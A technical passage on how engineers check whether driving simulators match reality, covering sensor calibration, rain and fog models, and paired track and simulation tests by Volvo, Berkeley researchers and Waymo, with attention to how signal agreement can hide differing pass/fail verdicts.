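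These results come from one motorway and one main version of the driving software, and they provide little evidence about pedestrians in a city. The test was open-loop, and the distance between plans is the same for a car 3 metres further along its lane as for one 3 metres to the side, almost in the next lane. Several of the corrections used points from the real recording. A simulator would not have those points for a new scene, so these corrections show which effects deserve attention but not how to reproduce them.

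Few studies trace sensor errors this far. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies in their review reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even reporting several measures does not show that a sensor error changed the verdict. Engineers can test that directly by adding the measured error to the simulation. In the pedestrian example, they could shorten the simulated lidar's range in steps from 80 to 60 metres to find the range at which the car no longer stops in time.

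### Calibration on a closed course

On a closed course, engineers can place targets at surveyed positions and record what the sensor returns. For lidar, they might set up panels of known reflectivity at several distances and angles, then adjust the simulated materials and detection threshold until the simulated returns match the real ones in number and strength. They can use metal reflectors with a known echo for radar, and colour charts and chequered boards for cameras. NVIDIA, for example, checked its simulated camera's geometry and colours against a real camera.

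NVIDIA's lidar validation white paper describes first comparing the simulated lidar with the real sensor's specification. This can catch a wrong range or beam pattern, but a specification is a weaker reference than measurements of the sensor in use. Rosenberger and colleagues require validation scenarios to differ from calibration scenarios, so engineers might calibrate on panels at 20 and 60 metres and validate on a mannequin at 40 and 80.

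Rosenberger and colleagues drove a car with lidar through a parking area at less than 10 km/h, past four parked cars, two small columns, a wall and a pedestrian with a shopping trolley, whose positions were all known. They then rebuilt the scene in simulation and compared the simulated lidar points with the real ones. For one parked car, the two sets of points looked fairly similar to the eye. But the occupied cells ratio tended to fall with distance, and the simple lidar model would have failed any requirement for a close match at long range.

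Some of that mismatch may have come from measurement error. Rosenberger and colleagues knew the positions of the cars and objects only to within about 10 centimetres, roughly the size of the grid cells, so even a perfectly simulated point could land in the wrong cell. They write that cells should be ten times larger than the position error for a highly meaningful result. Such cells would be about a metre wide, and a pedestrian would fit into one or two of them.

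In a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Elster (2024) used a more accurate "super reference" to check the sensors that recorded the vehicles' positions, then compared a radar model with a real radar at several stages of processing. Elster also used a satellite image to help trace the causes of the differences. Engineers can also record the same scene twice with the real sensor. If the two real recordings differ as much as the real and simulated ones do, engineers cannot conclude from the comparison that the simulator is wrong.

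To compare simulated cameras with real ones, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020, *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*) staged a scenario on a proving ground and rebuilt it in two simulators, covering day, night, fog and rain. They ran the same series-production object detector on the real and simulated video, so any difference in its performance had to come from the images. Using two simulators also let them see whether a mismatch was specific to one.

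Closed-course targets are usually clean, few and well separated, so they do not show how a lidar responds to a wet raincoat behind a bus shelter, or how a street full of metal railings affects a radar. A sensor model can match the real sensor's readings from every panel on the track and still be inaccurate in street conditions like these.

### Calibration from road recordings

Recordings from real roads include objects such as railings and raincoats. Engineers reconstruct the road, buildings and traffic, simulate the sensors from the same positions and compare the output with what the real sensors recorded. *LiDARsim* (2020), an earlier paper by Manivasagam and colleagues, used scans from real drives because scenes made by artists lacked variety and simple physics models left out reflectivity and beam angle. It also used machine learning to predict which lidar pulses would not return to the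 sensor. Hagn, in a dissertation on synthetic images, tuned a simulated camera's settings to minimise a measured difference between real and simulated data. As with brakes, engineers need recordings that were not used for tuning to validate the tuned model.

When simulated sensor data doesn't match a road recording, the cause is often unclear. The sensor model may be wrong, or the reconstructed scene may have a car in the wrong place or with the wrong paint. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) reduced this uncertainty by using identical real and simulated scenarios, which kept differences in traffic out of the comparison.

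A good match can also be misleading if the reconstruction depends on the sensor under test. If the lidar never registered a pedestrian in dark clothing, and nobody adds the person from another source, the rebuilt scene will show an empty pavement. The simulated data will then match the real data even though the pedestrian is missing from both. Recordings also cover only the views from the car's original route. If new software swerves where the old software went straight, the simulator has to produce views that no real sensor recorded.

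A software update can make part of the earlier sensor validation out of date, even when the sensors stay the same. Suppose the old detector found pedestrians at 60 metres in real data and 61 in simulation, so engineers judged the simulated lidar accurate. A retrained detector finds them at 70 metres in real data but 85 in simulation, because it relies on faint returns that the simulator reproduces badly. Simulation would then show an improvement of 24 metres, when the real improvement was 10. Engineers can run the new detector on the stored pairs of real and simulated data to check for this without another drive. A new sensor, or a change to the camera's image processing, may require new recordings.

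### Rain, fog and spray

Bad weather affects every stage of this comparison. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) separates the weakening of the signal in the air from secondary effects, such as drops on the sensor, false echoes from rain or fog, and changes in how well wet objects reflect. Most models cover only the weakening, and few of those that go further have been validated against real measurements.

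*SCOPE* (2024), a simulated dataset with three intensities of rain and fog, includes some of the secondary effects. Its rain streaks change with the camera's focal length, aperture and shutter speed, and drops appear on the windscreen or lens. Its lidar simulation traces beams through simulated raindrops and uses a probability model to alter each point in fog. This is much more detailed than fading the picture to grey, but the detail does not establish that a detector would respond to simulated rain as it does to real rain.

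Checking a fog model requires knowing how thick the real fog was. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance over which fog cuts contrast to 5%, the share of a lidar pulse that survives the trip to an object at distance R and back is roughly:

surviving share = e^(−6R/V)

If fog weakens the laser about as much as it weakens visible light, then for a pedestrian at 60 metres, 55% of the laser light survives when visibility is 600 metres, 30% at 300 metres and only 9% at 150 metres. A recording labelled "fog" could have been made at any of these visibilities. *FogDrive* (2026) compares driving datasets and lists three with real fog, none of which has a calibrated fog density. Engineers can tune a simulator until its fog resembles one of these recordings, but they cannot tell whether the simulator will still be accurate when visibility is halved.

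Spray from other vehicles poses a different problem because it moves with the traffic and can appear as a solid object in lidar data. Lambertenghi and colleagues include a study that calibrated a lidar and spray model with real measurements, so the methods used for reflectivity and range can also be applied to spray.

Water affects radar, which engineers often rely on when cameras and lidar struggle. In *Radar in the Rain*, Wachtel, Rothmeier and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly targets reflected the signals of two radars in several rain conditions. Wet asphalt increased multipath reflections and made the radars less accurate, so a simulator that adds raindrops but leaves the road dry would miss part of the effect. The researchers' rain model reproduced the loss of signal power within the limits of their measurements. They matched only the raw signal, so it is still unclear whether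 a tracker would lose the same vehicles in simulation as in real rain.

In *Evaluation of Automotive Radar Simulation Tools for Adverse Weather Conditions* (2024), Wachtel, Schüßler and colleagues compared measurements of dry and wet material samples with results from two simulation methods. A detailed electromagnetic simulation was moderately more accurate, while a simpler ray-based method needed less computing. Some materials reflected differently when damp, so engineers have to adjust the simulated materials as well as add rain.

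Wachtel's 2026 dissertation, *Analysing and Modelling Interference on Automotive Radar Sensors Generated by Water Drops*, reports that heavy rain and spray can noticeably weaken radar and make it worse at classifying objects. Salty water on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna, also had a significant effect. These findings suggest that radar is not a dependable backup in all weather. Wachtel studied signal strength but not changes in the angle or Doppler shift of the echoes, so a simulator based on this work alone could correctly reproduce the distance at which radar loses a car but still get the car's direction or speed wrong.

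Keeping the real sensor in the test reduces the modelling needed. In later research, Reway put real cameras and radars into a laboratory rig and fed them simulated scenes by over-the-air stimulation, which presents the scene to the sensor from outside, and by direct injection, which feeds in simulated data electronically and bypasses part of the sensor. The rig reproduced drives from a proving ground by day, at night and in rain, including scenarios inspired by Euro NCAP's tests. The real and simulated drives together produced more than two hours of data. Over-the-air stimulation consistently came closer to the real results.

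Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) also found an advantage in keeping physical sensors. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, they compared several kinds of simulated test with real runs of a small-scale car carrying a camera and lidar. Mixed reality, which combines a physical test with virtual elements, reproduced the car's perception most faithfully.

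In Reway's tests, perception performed worse in simulation than on the proving ground in most scenarios. Such a simulator is more likely to show failures that wouldn't occur in a real vehicle than to miss ones that would, but it can still miss them in scenarios where the simulated sensor performs too well. Reway concludes that developers could justifiably move daytime tests into simulation. They still need real drives for bad weather until the models of rain and other disturbances improve.

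## Running the same test on a track and in a simulator

A simulator's brakes and sensors can each match the real ones reasonably well while the whole simulated car still behaves differently, because small errors add up. Errors can also cancel out. If the simulated lidar detects pedestrians too early and the simulated brakes are too weak, the car may still stop in the right place, and correcting only the brakes would make the stopping position less accurate. Engineers look for such combined errors with paired tests, in which the same software drives through the same scenario in simulation and on a track. They can then compare signals recorded during the run, such as speed and distance, or the pass/fail results.

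### Volvo's comparison at AstaZero

Volvo Cars built a simulator called CSPAS to test the planning and control software of its automated cars. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes how the company checked the simulator by comparing signals from simulated and physical tests. The engineers based three kinds of scenario on the UN regulation for automated lane keeping and ran them at AstaZero, a Swedish test facility.

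| Scenario | Speed of Volvo's car | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary target | 70 km/h | A stopped vehicle blocks the lane | Response to a distant object, with plenty of time to plan |
| Cut-in | 30 km/h | A vehicle 60 m ahead, travelling at 20 km/h, takes 10 s to move into the lane and brakes at 1 m/s² | Response to a more urgent danger |
| Cut-out | 55 km/h, on a bend | The vehicle 40 m ahead leaves the lane in 4 s, revealing a stopped one | Response to an object that was hidden |

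The target was a soft dummy vehicle on a low, self-propelled platform. In the cut-in scenario, it followed a path that the engineers had exported from the simulated version. A robot in Volvo's car recorded positions but did not steer or control the speed.

The crew ran each scenario five times. The published results cover all five runs of the stationary-target and cut-in scenarios and four of the cut-out. Because a person started each run by hand, the cars were never in quite the same place at the same moment, and the engineers had to align the recordings:

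1. For each run, they found the distance to the target at which the car could first respond to it. In the cut-in scenario, for example, this was the distance when the other vehicle entered the lane.
2. They took the run with the shortest such distance and traced it back to an earlier moment, when the car was already driving steadily.
3. They used the distance to the target at that moment as the common starting point, working out from the recorded speeds when each of the other runs had reached it.

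They then tuned the simulated scenario to match the track. They set the simulated car's speed to the average initial speed of the real runs and made the target follow the path it had taken at AstaZero. They also adjusted the maximum range of the simulated sensors until the car first detected the target at a distance within the span recorded on the track.

Fei and colleagues used two measures to compare the signals. Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, is 1 when a plot of the simulated values against the real ones forms a perfect rising straight line, and 0 when there is no such relationship. The relative error measures how far apart the values are:

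relative error = √(mean of (real − simulated)²) / √(mean of real²)

They rated an error below 10% excellent, 10 to 20% good, 20 to 30% fair and anything higher poor.

| Scenario | Error in distance to target | Error in speed | Error in acceleration | Lowest *r* for any signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary target | 5–17% | 4–5% | 15–19% | 0.91 |
| Cut-in | 13–17% | 2–3% | 21–23% | 0.95 |
| Cut-out | 8–44% | 4–9% | 21–37% | 0.79 |

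Speed matched closely in every run. Acceleration matched less well, with errors of 22 to 29% for sideways acceleration on the bend. The worst result was for the distance to the stopped vehicle in one cut-out run, which had a correlation of only 0.79 and an error of 44%. The acceleration error was 37% in that run and 34% in another. Both are poor on Volvo's scale, although the paper describes the overall accuracy of the acceleration signals as good to fair.

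Fei and colleagues attribute these errors to "sub-optimal results on the test track" but do not explain what went wrong. A fault in the simulator does not explain the errors if the target strayed from its path, but if Volvo's car responded differently from one run to the next, the simulator failed to reproduce something that matters. Comparing the simulation with the average of the four real runs reduced the distance error to 14%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the odd run.

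### What the tuned sensors leave out

The sensors in CSPAS were ideal, except that other objects could block their view. The engineers calibrated the sensors' range to the track runs, so the simulated car detected the target at a realistic distance. That part of the match is therefore no evidence that CSPAS could predict the detection distance at night, in rain or with a retrained detector. At 70 km/h, a car that detects a stopped vehicle one second later has 19 metres less to brake in.

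The simulator also imitated the car's sensor fusion, the software that combines output from several sensors into one list of tracked objects. If an update to the real fusion software made the car lose track of a vehicle for half a second as it changed lanes, a simulated test would not show the fault unless the simulator's version had it too.

Volvo's results therefore support using CSPAS to test changes to planning and control, at speeds and in manoeuvres similar to those Volvo tested, but updates to perception need a different test.

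### Why matching curves can give different verdicts

None of Volvo's figures shows whether the simulated and real cars would have got the same test result. Suppose two cars brake from 20 m/s, the real one at 6 m/s² and the simulated one at 8 m/s². Both speeds fall in a straight line, so *r* is exactly 1 while both cars are moving. But the real car needs 33 metres to stop and the simulated one only 25. If there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time but the real one crashes. The relative error in speed until the simulated car stops is about 22%, which would count as fair on Volvo's scale.

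The relative error can miss a smaller difference that also changes the verdict because, like *r*, it is calculated over the whole run, while the verdict can depend on the last metre. For example, the real car's distance to an obstacle might fall from 60 metres to zero in evenly spaced measurements, with the simulated distance always one metre longer. Then *r* is again 1 and the relative error is only about 3%, which is rated excellent, but the real car touches the obstacle and the simulated car stops a metre short.

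Fei and colleagues also report that the correlations were statistically significant. This result rules out only that the real and simulated signals were unrelated, which is unlikely anyway when two cars brake for the same obstacle. To check whether the simulator gives the right verdicts, engineers have to compare the verdicts from the track and the simulator, along with the smallest gap and any impact speed.

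### Counting the verdicts

Suppose engineers run 100 paired tests and sort them by verdict:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 90 | 1 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 5 | 4 |

The track and the simulator gave the same result in 94% of the tests, but the simulator missed one of the car's five failures on the track. Five of the nine simulated failures were false alarms.

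The agreement rate is high mainly because most tests are easy to pass. A broken simulator that reported a pass on every test would agree with the track 95% of the time, more often than the simulator in the table, but would miss every failure. The simulator in the table has nine failures against the track's five, so it would meet Waymo's condition that simulation produce at least as many collisions as the track tests.

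One miss in five is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. To show that the simulator misses fewer than 10% of real failures, engineers would need 29 failures on the track, all of which also occurred in simulation (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the car fails 5% of its track tests, collecting 29 failures takes about 580 tests. It is easier to show that few simulated passes fail on the track. By the 3/*n* rule used for road miles, if the car passed 300 tests in simulation and then passed all of them on the track, that would put the share that fail below 1%.

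Crews can collect failures faster by choosing harder scenarios, but this changes the share of simulated passes that are wrong. In the table, 1 of the 91 simulated passes failed on the track. If the car instead failed half of its track tests, and the simulator still missed a fifth of the failures and gave false alarms at the same rate, about 17% of the simulated passes would be wrong. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a figure from routine scenarios, such as "99% of simulated passes are confirmed", also holds for emergencies.

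The choice of tests to repeat also matters. A crew that repeated on the track only the tests the software failed in simulation could find false alarms, but it would miss cases where the software passes in simulation and fails on the track.

### A hesitating pedestrian

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the motoring association AAA and LG Electronics repeated both passed and failed simulation tests on a track (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). They used a Lincoln MKZ controlled by Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. As the car turned right at a junction, a pedestrian started crossing the road, stopped partway and then carried on.

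The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They ran 1,294 simulations, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulations. They then picked seven cases and staged them at GoMentum with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

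| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs of simulated-unsafe cases were unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs of simulated-safe cases were safe. This is good evidence that simulation helped to find dangerous cases, because choosing at random from a set in which only 2% are unsafe would rarely have produced one. It is much weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted, because one unsafe run among the 15 runs of simulated-safe cases would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 28%, even if the runs were independent.

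Both percentages are based on runs rather than cases, and three of the seven cases were safe in some track runs and unsafe in others. Of the two cases that were unsafe in simulation, one was unsafe in two of four track runs and the other in three of four. One case that was safe in simulation was unsafe in one of three track runs. A crew that ran each case only once could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about the simulator.

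The distances varied just as much. In five runs of one case, the car's closest approach to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. In the one case that was safe in simulation but went wrong on the track, the car came within 1.9 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.9 metres in simulation. That simulated distance was larger than in one of the cases the researchers had chosen as comfortably safe, so a large margin in simulation did not guarantee a safe result on the track.

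Part of this variation came from the equipment, which could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment. Instead, someone set a timer when the car moved off and started the dummy by hand when it ran out. To separate such errors from errors in the simulator, the researchers measured what the car and dummy had done in four of the track runs and simulated each of those runs five times. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

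Fremont and colleagues compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest mismatch between two paths in space and time. A gap of one metre at a single point counts as 1, and so does a delay of one second throughout. The average distance between a real run and its simulations was 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same run. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car. The simulator was deterministic, so they attributed the differences between repeated simulations to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

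The recordings also suggested why six runs had been unsafe. In four, Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining run, the only one in which the car hit the dummy, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulator with ideal sensors, like Volvo's, could not have reproduced that failure.

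Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each. That is roughly two and a half person-hours per run, for one junction and one dummy. At that rate, the 580 tests in the earlier example would take eight people more than 20 days.

### A model car and a spoiled picture

A model car makes it practical to run hundreds of tests both on a track and in a simulator. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car with a camera, on an 11-metre track with four bends. They built a copy of the track in the Donkey Car simulator, adjusted the simulated camera to match the real one, and calibrated the real car's steering to the simulator's steering angles. Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each had to keep the car on the track at up to 5 km/h, with no traffic.

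In normal conditions, all three networks completed 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track. The simulated and real steering commands showed no statistically significant difference, so comparing only those would have made the simulator seem accurate. But the car's position on the track did differ, and the real car followed a less smooth path with more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay before the real steering responded may explain these differences.

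The researchers then degraded the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 effects, such as blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 paired tests. They scored each failure by how early it happened and whether the car found its way back to the track. The score was the same in both settings in 58% of the pairs, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

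The overall pass rates barely showed this. The car completed a clean lap in 88 of the 285 simulated tests and 79 of the 285 real ones, a difference of three percentage points. But when Stocco and colleagues checked 86 simulated passes against the physical track, 25 of them (29%) failed there.

Adversarial attacks produced the opposite error. These attacks add a faint pattern to the image, calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. They were less harmful on the real track than in simulation in 16 of 36 paired tests, and more harmful in none. The researchers think the natural variation in real images makes the pattern less effective. The simulator understated the harm from blurred images and overstated the harm from adversarial ones, so no single safety margin would correct both errors.

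These percentages are a poor guide to full-size cars, both because the test car was smaller and because of how the experiment was run. The researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the simulated and real cars ran software of the same design but with different learned values. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the training rather than the simulator. Each combination ran for only one lap, so some mismatches may be due to chance. The "fog" was a digital effect added to the camera image in both settings, so the experiment did not test whether simulated fog resembles real fog.

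The researchers also tried a way of choosing which simulated passes to repeat. During each simulated lap, they ran the network many times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off. If the steering commands varied widely, they treated the network as uncertain. The half of the passes with higher uncertainty contained 21 of the 25 real failures, whereas a random half would contain about 12.

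Stocco and colleagues report that this method missed 5% of severe failures. That figure matches the four missed failures as a share of all 86 tests, but they were 19% of the 21 severe failures. The method is useful for deciding what to test first on a track, but using it to skip the other half of the tests would be risky, particularly since the researchers set the cut-off using the same data.

### Real car, virtual traffic

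In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track or sits on a test bench. It repeatedly sends its position and speed to a simulator, which calculates where virtual vehicles and pedestrians are relative to it. The simulator passes this information to the driving software, and the car brakes or steers in response. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 28 studies that used this method with a car on a road or track and four with a car on a test bench.

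A virtual pedestrian can step out at the same moment in every run, which would have solved the problem with the hand-started dummy at GoMentum. Nobody is hurt if the car fails to stop, so crews can test at speeds that would be too dangerous with real vehicles. The brakes, tyres and onboard computer are real, so the method is well suited to testing updates that change how or when the car brakes.

How well it tests perception depends on where the virtual pedestrian enters the software. Some platforms add the pedestrian to the list of detected objects, which bypasses the detector, as Volvo's ideal sensors did. Others insert the pedestrian into the sensor data, so the detector has to find them, but the pedestrian's image is synthetic.

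Delay in the loop can also create false confidence. If the simulator uses a position that is 0.05 seconds old, a car travelling at 20 m/s is already a metre closer to the pedestrian than the simulator calculates. The software then sees the pedestrian a metre too far away and may brake too late, but the car could still pass the test if it is judged on the simulator's distances. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the delay and correcting for it.

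Vehicle-in-the-loop results therefore also need checking against fully physical tests. Fei and colleagues describe one such comparison, made by Riedmaier and colleagues in 2018. Riedmaier's team developed a driving function to control the car's speed and first tested it on a proving ground, where precise measuring equipment supplied the positions of surrounding objects in place of the car's own sensor. They then recreated the measured conditions with the real vehicle in the loop and again with software alone, and compared both with the track results using a set of performance measures. Because the measuring equipment replaced the sensor, the comparison tested the speed control and the vehicle but not perception.

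In 2022, Donà and colleagues used a similar method but gave the vehicle simulated camera images, so the test also covered perception. They left out sideways motion because their set-up limited steering. That would be a serious gap in testing an update that makes the vehicle swerve more often, but not in testing one that changes only straight-line braking.

Other researchers have compared more aspects of the car's movement. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the AD-VILS study measured speed, path, steering and turning rate. Tettamanti and colleagues compared a real car in virtual traffic with the same manoeuvres in pure simulation. These studies also compared signals, so close agreement would not show whether both tests reach the same verdict.

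### How rarely researchers compare verdicts

Little of the research addresses that question, according to an October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues. Of the 235 studies it covers, 76% try to reduce the reality gap, and the rest only measure it. Reducing the gap does not show that what remains is small enough for a release decision, and 15 of the 103 studies that only proposed an improvement did not substantively evaluate it.

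Of the 61 studies that used more than one of the review's four groups of measures, nine used at least three and three used all four. Only eight of the 235 studies reported pass/fail rates or disengagement rates (how often the automated system stopped driving or a person took over). The number of studies that contain verdicts is somewhat higher, because the review lists Fremont and colleagues' experiment under collision rates instead.

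Recent work on full-size cars has not changed the overall findings much. A 2025 study by Ganesan and colleagues compared the open-source driving software Autoware in simulation and on a real electric vehicle, but the review lists only speed, path and steering measures for that study. Arango and colleagues' *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* (2026) is one of only three studies in the review that operated a full-size vehicle, compared simulation directly with reality and reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. The review classifies studies by what they measured, so its counts do not show how often simulated and real tests gave the same verdict.

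Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks of paired runs, published with the full table of passes and failures. They want separate rates for false confidence and false alarms, and separate results for routine scenarios and for those close to the pass mark. This would require much more openness than is usual now, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other test material.

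They also propose an experiment to find out how much track testing a developer can safely skip after an update. Researchers would change the driving software, the simulator or a sensor, then repeat either all the paired tests or only those the change seemed likely to affect. They would then count the serious disagreements that the smaller set missed.

The review's search covered only English-language papers in the Scopus database, published since 2018, whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained particular terms. Three reviewers divided most of the screening, and a second person did not check every decision. The reviewers also kept only work from publishers and venues whose peer review they could verify, which excluded industrial reports. The review's counts therefore omit any paired verdicts that developers keep in their own files, which could number in the thousands.

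## Comparing simulation with driving on public roads

A fleet records far more driving on public roads than crews can stage on a track, and engineers can recreate any of those drives in simulation. This gives them thousands of pairs of real and simulated drives at little cost. But nobody can repeat a public-road scene with new software, so the real drive in each pair shows only what happened with the software or person driving at the time.

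### Replaying a recorded drive

To recreate a recorded drive in simulation, engineers place the simulated car where the real one was, with the same speed and acceleration. They give the software the recorded sensor data and move the other road users along their recorded paths. If the simulated car runs the same software version as the real car, it should drive almost the same way, and a large, repeatable difference suggests an error in the simulator. If it runs a new version, a difference may come from the update, the simulator or both.

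Suppose the real car drove at a steady 15 m/s with another car 20 metres behind it. In simulation, the new software version brakes at 3 m/s² because of a pedestrian near the kerb. The simulated car is 1.5 metres behind the real car's recorded position after one second of braking and 13.5 metres behind after three. The recorded camera images still show the street from the real car's position, so the pedestrian looks 13.5 metres closer than they should at that point.

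The car behind also keeps to its recorded path, and after 3.7 seconds it hits the simulated car at a closing speed of 11 m/s. A real driver who started braking at 4 m/s² after 1.5 seconds would have stopped about 7 metres short, but one who took 2.5 seconds to react would have hit the car. Whether the cars would really have collided therefore depends on how quickly the driver behind reacted, and the recorded drive contains no such reaction.

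When updated software drives the car off the recorded path, redrawing the sensor data from the new position solves only part of the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that even a learned simulator that matches its recordings may be inaccurate once the car leaves that path. Replaying recorded drives is therefore most reliable for updates that barely change how the car drives.

### Scoring simulated road users

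Engineers can replace the recorded road users with models that react. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which introduced a public competition for such models, argues that they must be able to respond to anything the self-driving car does.

The competition gives each model one second of recorded traffic, and the model simulates the next eight seconds 32 times (*UniMM*, 2025). The scoring program then uses those 32 runs to estimate how probable the real continuation was. For example, if a real car slowed to 8 m/s, the model scores well on speed if half the runs put the car near that speed, and badly if only one did. This is fairer than measuring the distance from the recorded path, because a driver at a junction might reasonably have turned either way.

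The program repeats this for three groups of measures: speed, acceleration and turning; collisions and the distance and time to the nearest danger; and whether vehicles stay on the road. A weighted average gives a realism score from 0 to 1. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition. The best learned models scored higher, though SUMO is easier to interpret and needs less computing power.

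A high score is only indirect evidence that a model will react correctly to an update. Each recording shows only what happened after the original driver's actions, so it cannot show how people would have responded if the car had braked earlier. Rare behaviour also has little effect on the score. Something drivers do in one encounter in a thousand would appear in only about 3% of sets of 32 runs, so never producing a distracted driver barely lowers a model's score.

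Models of other drivers can also be inaccurate in the last seconds before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that in real crashes, vehicles brake harder as the collision approaches. In scenarios from two earlier crash generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating towards the self-driving car. Engineers who tested an update against such drivers would probably see more collisions than on real roads, and at higher speeds.

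These weaknesses matter most when engineers use simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, which is about 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The estimate comes from about 6,000 simulated episodes in which the software received the exact positions of everything around it. The paper presents the result as validation of TeraSim's ability to estimate crash rates, but a rate for human drivers cannot confirm a rate for Autoware, which would require crash records from real cars running the same software.

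### What would have happened without the safety driver

Waymo keeps the replay short. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe what the company did when a safety driver took over during 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019:

1. Engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. The software then controlled a simulated car for a few seconds.
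2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, a model of human collision avoidance replaced that person's recorded movements, and they checked again.
4. They estimated the severity of any remaining contact from its speed and angle, using methods based on national crash data.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The engineers ran the simulations with the software version that had been in the car at the time. Waymo had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve its newest version, so testing that version on the same takeovers could have made it look better than it was. A developer has the same problem if it tests release candidates on old takeovers that engineers have already used to correct the software.

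The paper also includes 65,000 miles without a safety driver, from January 2019 to September 2020. In total it counts 47 contacts, however slight:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
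| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Two more real contacts appear in the simulated column, because they happened after a takeover and the simulation predicted a worse outcome without it.

In every real rear-end contact, someone ran into the back of Waymo's car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. The evidence about conflicts at junctions comes almost entirely from simulation. Five of the eight most serious contacts, those in which an airbag went off or would have been expected to, were also simulated. Counting only the real contacts gives about 3 per million miles, compared with nearly 8 when simulated ones are included, and so badly underestimates how often the software needed help.

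The larger figure depends on how Waymo modelled other people. Its models produce one fixed response to a given situation, although real drivers vary. In the simulated head-on collision, a car was driving the wrong way at night. Waymo's simulated car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The analysts assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, but an alert driver might have avoided the collision.

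The method can also miss collisions. If the simulated car did not overlap with anyone's recorded path, the engineers did no further modelling. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases might have ended in contact, for example if another driver had been distracted. They also say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about severe injuries, and none of the 47 contacts was serious enough to make a severe injury likely.

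### Checking a predicted rate against driverless miles

Driverless operation tests these predictions directly, because nobody is there to take over. The supervised miles produced 46 of the 47 contacts, or about 7.5 per million miles. At that rate, the expected number in Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles would be about half a contact. There was one, when another car ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle. This is consistent with the prediction, but with so few miles, it is also consistent with any true rate from 0.4 to 86 per million.

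A stronger check would compare a prediction made before the safety drivers left with a later count of every contact, however minor, involving the same software in the same area. Ten million driverless miles at the predicted rate would produce about 75 contacts, enough to measure the true rate to within about 25%. Waymo's fleet can now cover that distance in a few weeks. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers don't test the simulator's accuracy, because the cars could be much safer than people even if the simulator had predicted twice or half the actual number of crashes.

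### Putting the software into fatal crashes

Waymo studied severe collisions by simulating its software in real crashes that had not involved its vehicles. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) examined the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm that did not know the purpose of the work reconstructed the 91 crashes it had enough material for. The researchers then left out vehicles such as motorcycles and heavy lorries, and roads where the software could not drive. They ran 91 simulations of the remaining 72 crashes, replacing one road user with Waymo's system in each simulation.

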